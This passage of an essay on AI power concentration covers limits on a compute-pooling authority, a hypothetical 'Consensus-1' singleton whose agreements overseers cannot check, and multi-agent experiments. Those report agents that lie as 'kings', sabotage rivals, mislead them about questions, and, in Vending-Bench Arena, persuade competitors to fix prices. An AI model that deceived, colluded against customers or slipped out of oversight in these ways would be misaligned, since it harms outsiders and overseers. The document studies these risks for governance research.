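An authority that can punish its strongest member may be able to rule all of them. One way to limit it is to make it stronger than any single member but weaker than all of them together. Suppose that every member gives the authority the same fraction *f* of its compute, and that the largest member started with a share *s* of the total. The authority then has more than the largest member keeps if

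*f* > *s*/(1 + *s*)

The members together still have more than the authority as long as *f* is below 50%.

| Largest member's starting share | Range of *f* that meets both conditions |
|---|---|
| 25% | 20% to 50% |
| 35% | 26% to 50% |
| 52% | 34% to 50% |
| 75% | 43% to 50% |

The range is wide when members are equals and narrow when one dominates. The authority could manage with a smaller share if other members helped it against a cheat. But if the members failed to unite against the authority, as Qin's rivals did against Qin, even 40% could be too much. If the authority uses its compute to improve its own AI while the members may not, it could outgrow any limit on its starting share.

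PJM and the High Authority never posed this danger. PJM owns no power plants and the High Authority had no police, but both could rely on national courts, so they did not need to be stronger than their members. States have no such courts above them, and AI systems beyond human control would not either.

Forethought's plan fits none of the cases in the table, because it is meant to give the project at least a temporary monopoly on building AGI. Its author lists concentration of power among his main hesitations but considers control by several democracies safer than control by one country. In that design, the project's power has to be limited from inside, through votes, divided keys and kill switches. Riker thought that decentralised political parties protected the American states more than written guarantees did, because national politicians depended on local organisations for their careers.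 The equivalent for an AI project would be engineers, guards and directors who answer to different governments, but that protection weakens as AI systems take over their jobs.

An expiry date can also give members a chance to correct mistakes. The treaty that founded the Coal and Steel Community ran for fifty years and lapsed in 2002. Forethought's draft is an interim arrangement that members must replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This deadline helps only if members can still refuse to renew the authority's powers. Refusal would be realistic if competitors soon caught up with whoever built AGI first, which *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes as one possible outcome, but not if the project had gained an overwhelming lead.

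Consensus-1 has no such limit. Once it runs on most of the world's chips, nobody can vote it out, and even the systems that designed it are not entirely sure they built their agreement into its goals correctly. By Bostrom's definition it would probably be a singleton, even though it serves several parties. The world leaders in the scenario accept it because they believe the treaty is much narrower than it is and see few alternatives to war. They also have no way to check what the AI systems have agreed among themselves.

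## What AI agents have done when resources ran short

Several research groups have tested how AI agents share a scarce resource. Each agent is a language model that receives a description of a situation, chooses an action and sees the result before choosing again. The resources are simulated and most of the models are small, but the agents make their own choices, unlike the characters in the Consensus-1 scenarios.

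### Agents that pay for their own reasoning

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made five small models pay energy for every token they generated. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Three of the models have about 4 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, and the other two have 8 and 9 billion. If a model has *S* billion parameters and generates *T* tokens, it pays

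energy = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*

A thousand tokens therefore cost 30 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion.

The agents earn energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that correctly answer the same question split the reward. On each of 30 simulated days, the agents recommend actions to one another, and then each chooses to attempt a question, donate energy or do nothing. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some. Hansen and colleagues ran the game five times with each agent instructed to maximise its own energy and five times with each instructed to maximise the group's total.

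| Model | Days active, own energy | Days active, group's energy | Share of actions spent donating, group's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30 | 30 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

When each agent sought energy for itself, none donated, and the two largest models shut down in every run. Under the formula, large models use more energy, but these two shut down mainly because they wrote too much. Qwen3.5-9B generated roughly 10,000 tokens a day, compared with about 4,200 for Gemma4-E4B.

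When the agents' goal was the group's energy, they made 59 donations to the two largest models across the five runs, and no other agent received more than three. The two largest still shut down in every run, though later. Gemma4-E4B, which donated the most, shut down in two of the five runs, and Qwen3.5-4B shut down in one.

With this generosity, the five agents' total active days rose only from 109 to 112, out of a possible 150, and a rough calculation from the averages suggests that the group earned about a fifth less energy from its answers. The two largest models used more than twice as much energy as they earned, so each rescue mostly led to more losses. The agents seem to have taken the instruction as a reason to keep everyone running, but the group would probably have had more energy if they had let the two largest models stay off.

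In another version, Hansen and colleagues removed model size from the formula, so each token used less energy for every agent. No agent shut down under either instruction, and none donated, even to increase the group's energy. The agents therefore used donations to rescue one another rather than to even out their energy.

To create scarcity, the researchers cut the number of questions from twelve to six a day. Agents pursuing their own energy behaved much as before. The three small models stayed active throughout, the two largest always shut down, and nobody donated. With the group instruction, about a quarter of Gemma4-E4B's actions were again donations, and it shut down in three of the five runs. The shortage was milder than it sounds, because six questions were still enough for five agents. The shorter list may also have saved energy, because the agents used fewer tokens to choose from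 it.

In the sabotage version, an agent could spend 10 units to make one question worthless to everybody. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times, and only when pursuing its own energy. Sabotage was a poor choice in this game because it used up the agent's action for the day and spoiled only one question out of twelve. The agents also had no reason to care about their rank, whereas a developer in a race can gain from a rival's loss. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect agents to show restraint when sabotage would benefit them.

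Agents seeking energy for themselves did find a way to hinder others that used less energy. They more often recommended one question to several rivals while planning to attempt a different one, which would have made the rivals split a reward. They also sometimes asked rivals to donate energy to them.

### Shared reserves that run down

In the Energy Society, new questions appear every day, no matter how many the agents answered the day before. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead tested a resource that heavy use can exhaust. Four copies of the same model represent households that share an energy reserve with a capacity of 60 kilowatt-hours. Each household has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours during the day and needs 10 at night, so together they need 11 kilowatt-hours a day from the reserve.

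The reserve renews fastest when it is half full, and hardly at all when it is nearly full or nearly empty. The researchers varied only the speed of renewal. They told each agent to keep its own electricity running for as long as the game lasted, and warned it that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but did not tell it to cooperate or to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see how much each of the others took, and they did not know that the game would end after 24 rounds.

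The table gives the average shortfall below the level at which the reserve renews fastest. Each figure comes from ten runs.

| Fastest possible renewal per round | Needed per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 11 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 11 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 11 | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 | 11 | 39% | 46% | 58% |

All three models preserved the reserve until their needs exceeded the fastest rate at which it could renew. In the scarcest condition, the agents almost emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They then had to buy costly power from the grid, and made more than 90% of those purchases in the second half of the game.

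They could have avoided this by using slightly less electricity. In the scarcest condition, the four households needed 1.83 kilowatt-hours more than the reserve could renew, or about 0.46 each. Ignoring storage losses, they could have saved the reserve if each had cut its nightly use by less than 5%, and the rules let them switch off some of their demand. Drawing a net 11 kilowatt-hours every round would have emptied the reserve in the tenth round, but the models took between 14 and 20 rounds on average, perhaps because they held back a little or used their private batteries first.

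Selfishness alone does not explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95 per round but drain it with one of 0.90. The models' results resembled those of users with a factor between 0.90 and 0.92. The researchers do not claim that the models discount the future at that rate, because an agent that planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve renews would produce the same pattern. When they let the models reason for longer, Gemini's shortfall fell from 46% to 10%, but the other two models did not clearly improve.

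Agents showed much the same weakness in an earlier simulation, GovSim. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave groups of five agents a shared fishery, pasture or river and let them talk between rounds. Most models ruined the resource, and even the best model preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti's team attributed most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects.

People did better in a similar game. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of agents that used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Players picked apples from six trees, and a tree disappeared for good if someone took its last apple. A program that picked apples greedily played alongside them, and the researchers removed apples at random one to three times in each game.

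The people usually left apples on the trees, while the GPT-4 agents tended to pick them all. When the researchers made the game four times longer and slowed the regrowth, people still kept about 60% of the trees. The researchers did not run the longer version with the AI agents, which had exhausted the apples before the end of the original game.

Part of the gap may come from perception, since people saw the orchard on a screen while GPT-4 received a written summary of a map made of text characters. An agent that can't easily tell which apple is the last on its tree may pick it and destroy the tree by accident.

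### One member with more power

In all these games, the agents have equal rights to the resource, but Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one of four agents more power than the others. The group shares a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round, the agents take money out, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone.

Borah tested four versions. In the first, all four agents choose at the same time and may take up to $30 each. In the second, a "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" also chooses last and may take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king also first tells the others how large the pool is, and may lie. The four agents in each group are copies of the same model, and they cannot talk to or punish one another.

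The table shows how often the pool lasted all twelve rounds for six of the eleven models. Each percentage comes from five runs, so 40% means two runs.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
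| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models, survival fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. Most of the decline came from the king's right to take everything, and lying made it somewhat worse.

A king that empties the pool early also hurts itself. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. If the other three agents take $15 each, $75 is left for the king. If the king also takes $15, it earns $5 + $15 = $20, and the pool returns to $120 for the next round. If it takes all $75, it earns $25 and the game ends. By emptying the pool in the first round, the king therefore gains an extra $5 but gives up about $20 in each of the eleven rounds that would have followed.

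GPT-4o-mini kings took an average of 96% of what was left and destroyed the pool in the first round of every run. Yet when Borah separately tested whether the model could pick a sustainable amount, it answered every question correctly. In the runs that lasted, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round and then took a large share, as a patient, self-interested king would.

The payoffs may explain why equal agents did so much better here than in GovSim. Each agent immediately earned a quarter of whatever the group left in the pool, so an agent gained only about 8 cents by taking an extra dollar. In GovSim, agents earned nothing from a fish left in the lake until somebody caught it.

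### Limited capacity and built-in groups

Some resources, such as charging stations, cannot be used up but can serve only a certain number of users at once. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents competing for between one and six places. In each round, every agent either requests a place or holds back. If there are enough places for all the requests, the agents that requested one gain a point and the others lose one. If there are too many requests, the agents that held back gain the point instead.

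Johnson used very small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model read a list of recent demand and predicted the next number, and a program turned the prediction into a probability of requesting a place. Johnson then added features one at a time, letting agents use different models, learn whether to follow or oppose their model's prediction, and join groups of agents with similar tendencies.

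The effect of these features depended on the ratio of capacity to population. When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest agents, which flipped weighted coins, overloaded the system least. With more places, agents that had different models and could learn caused almost no overload. Grouping reduced overload when places were scarce, by 11.9 percentage points when there were only two places, but increased it slightly when places were plentiful.

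The simplest agents make a request with a probability equal to the capacity divided by seven. Since they decide independently, they overload the system about 32% of the time when there are two places and 36% when there are five. The grouped agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own, so all seven rarely made requests at once. They typically made three or four requests in total, whatever the capacity, which is too many for two places but safe for five. This explains most of the reversal.

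Johnson recommends identical, cheap software if seven cars share two charging stations and, if they share five, more varied models that can learn. But Johnson set the simplest agents' odds to match the capacity, an advantage that real devices might lack. The other agents had to rely on their models' predictions. Low overload is also a limited measure of success, since three cars at five stations avoid overload but leave two stations empty.

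Johnson also reports that some agents did well while the system failed. With only one place, the system was overloaded 91.5% of the time, but grouped agents that followed their model's prediction won 84% of their rounds. Most of these wins must have come from holding back during an overload, rather than from seizing the resource at the others' expense.

A separate program put the agents into groups, so the experiment is not evidence that AI agents form rival blocs on their own. Johnson leaves open whether they would form groups by themselves. He cites a related test in which much larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse in the same game than smaller ones, so the models' small size may not be the cause of the overload.

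### Cooperation between sellers and between buyers

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found much more cooperation. In most of its experiments, two copies of Google's Gemini Pro played each other for ten rounds. In one game, the agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, and each received a share in proportion to its bid. The full capacity was worth 2 to either agent. At the Nash equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5, gets half the capacity and earns 0.5 after paying its bid. If both bid only 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9.

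The agents learned to lower their bids together, but they had been told that lower bids would benefit everyone, advised to signal their willingness to cooperate, and told to punish a rival that took advantage. The experiment shows that the model can carry out such a plan, but it doesn't show that the model would think of one on its own.

The second game was Cournot's model of competition. Both agents first produced 5 units, the Nash equilibrium, and earned 25 each. In the second round, one of them cut its output to 4, and the other followed two rounds later. By the fifth round, both were producing 3.75 and earning about 28. The researchers then made one agent raise its output to 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat. The other responded by producing 5, but returned to 3.75 after the first cut its output sharply.

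Yao and colleagues call the result socially optimal because it maximises the two agents' combined payoff, but the agents' customers lose, as they do with any cartel. In the bidding game, the total paid for the network falls from 1 to 0.2, so the agents gain at the owner's expense. AI agents that buy compute for rival developers could likewise drive down the price a cloud company receives.

Other experiments have produced collusion without such detailed advice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which AI agents settled on high prices or divided up markets without explicit instructions to do so. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email one another. The company reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, had persuaded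 its competitors to charge the same prices.

### Why the results differ

Differences in instructions explain much of the disagreement. In the Energy Society, one sentence about whose energy to maximise determined whether agents donated. Yao and colleagues' agents moved to the Nash equilibrium when told to consider only the current round. When told only to maximise their total over many rounds, they changed their actions slowly and experimented little. In the bidding game, they cooperated once the instructions also explained how both could gain. In experiments on sharing, the instructions may therefore affect the result more than scarcity does.

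Some models also cooperate by default. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and let them contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of 120 units, every agent could lose whatever it had left, with a probability that the researchers varied. At a probability of 20%, an agent in a group that contributes nothing can expect to keep 32 units, compared with 20 if all six contribute equally to reach 120. At 80% it can expect to keep only 8, so contributing is better. The two choices are equally good at 50%.

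Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although they could only lose by doing so. Several correctly identified the choice with the higher expected payoff but did not change their contributions to match. The instructions had hinted at an equal split and said that the group "must" reach its target. More neutral wording made little difference, but most models contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own cash mattered. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

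An agent with a fixed habit can look cooperative among copies of itself but fail when grouped with different agents. When Huynh and colleagues mixed two models in one group, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round could make the group miss its target. This also weakens the evidence from Borah and from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, because rival developers' systems would not be copies of one another.

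Communication usually helped the agents. When agents in the Energy Society pursued their own energy, they attempted the same question about 13 times a run with discussion, and 21 times when Hansen and colleagues removed it. But discussion used up tokens, so the agents stayed active longer without it. In the apple game, talking helped GPT-4 agents much more than it helped people, who already did well without it. Both the agents and the people mainly exchanged information and seldom made agreements. In Vending-Bench Arena, by contrast, email gave the sellers a way to fix prices at their customers' expense.

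None of the commons experiments gave the agents the monitors and small penalties that Ostrom found in long-lived communities. These may not be enough by themselves. In an experiment Borah cites, agents could pay to punish those that contributed too little, but models trained for extended reasoning tended to opt out and let others pay.

Cooperation also depends on how much of the game remains. In the Cournot game, one of Yao and colleagues' agents raised its output slightly in the ninth round and stopped cooperating altogether in the tenth, as theory predicts when the end is known. The households that drained their reserve did not know when their game would end, so they cannot have been rushing to use up what was left in the last round, and poor planning is a likelier cause.

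The choice of model affects the outcome in ways that are hard to predict, so developers can't assume without testing that a more capable model will share better or worse. GPT-5's kings destroyed the pool in every run, while those of the older GPT-4o preserved it. Extra reasoning helped Gemini with the energy reserve but did not help GPT or Grok. Yao and colleagues' agents behaved erratically when they saw only the combined output of several rivals, although that total was enough to work out their own profits.

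### Which strategies spread

A strategy that works well for a group may still disappear if users copy whichever agents earn the most. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write 9,216 strategies for three games about shared resources. They told the models to favour the group in half of them and the individual user in the rest. They then simulated 512 users who tended to switch to the kind of strategy that had earned others more.

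Group size made a large difference. The table shows the users' total payoff at the end, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best possible).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a renewable resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, 81% to 91% of users ended up with selfish strategies. In small groups, chance sometimes puts several cooperators together, and they earn more than users in selfish groups, so others copy them. This rarely happens in large groups, because nearly all of them contain a similar mix of cooperators and selfish users.

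In Huynh and colleagues' game, the agent that contributes least in a group always earns the most, because every member faces the same risk. If the whole population is a single group, the least generous model therefore spreads, even as the group fails more often. When the researchers instead drew groups of six at random from a population of 30, the model that contributed exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk.

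Both studies suggest that cooperation spreads more easily when users can compare several small groups than when everyone belongs to one large group. They leave out much that could change the result. The users in Willis and colleagues' simulation can't build reputations, make agreements or refuse to deal with selfish agents. Real customers also choose an AI system for its price and quality.

### What carries over to powerful systems

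Researchers can change a single condition in an experiment with AI agents and run it again. Borah could give one agent more power and leave the other rules alone, whereas historians cannot rerun the West Indies Federation with Jamaica half as large. Such tests can also reveal failures that would be missed by examining one agent at a time. Each household that drained the reserve made requests that looked reasonable, and the problem was visible only in the sequence of all four agents' requests over many rounds.

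The experiments are much less informative about how many powerful actors would survive. Researchers usually fix the number of agents in advance and do not let them merge, form alliances or copy themselves. In the Energy Society, the number of active agents can fall, and it usually fell from five to three when each agent pursued its own energy. The two that shut down used more energy than they could recover, like a developer that cannot earn back its training costs. But the survivors could only keep their surplus or give it away. They couldn't use it to buy the chips of the agents that shut down or to train better versions of themselves, so they couldn't extend a lead in the way that could produce a singleton.

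A powerful system with lasting goals would also have much more to lose. The agents in these games get their goals from a few lines of text and pursue them for a few dozen rounds. An agent that shuts down in one run starts the next with a full supply of energy. A system that wanted to control a data centre for decades might be more careful with a shared resource, or more willing to attack a rival that threatened its supply. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated in large numbers without anyone telling them to. This makes it harder to assume that agents will act separately outside these games, but it does not show that OpenAI's agents had lasting goals of their own.

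A king that destroys a pool worth 240 to it in order to gain 25 is making a mistake, as are households that lose their power supply because they would not cut their use by 5%. More capable systems should make fewer such mistakes, although Borah's results for GPT-5 show that progress is uneven. Price-fixing, however, benefits the agents that do it, and better planning should make it easier. Today's experiments may therefore exaggerate the danger that AI systems will ruin a shared resource by accident and understate the danger that they will cooperate against outsiders.

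Habits learned in training could make that prediction wrong. The models in Huynh and colleagues' experiment kept contributing their share even when they could work out that it would not benefit them. A stronger model might keep this habit if its developers kept training for it, or lose it if they trained the model to win contests against others. A useful test would let agents from different developers hold assets for many months and trade, make binding agreements and sabotage one another, with each action profitable at some times and unprofitable at others. This would distinguish agents that share only when it is profitable from agents that share by habit.
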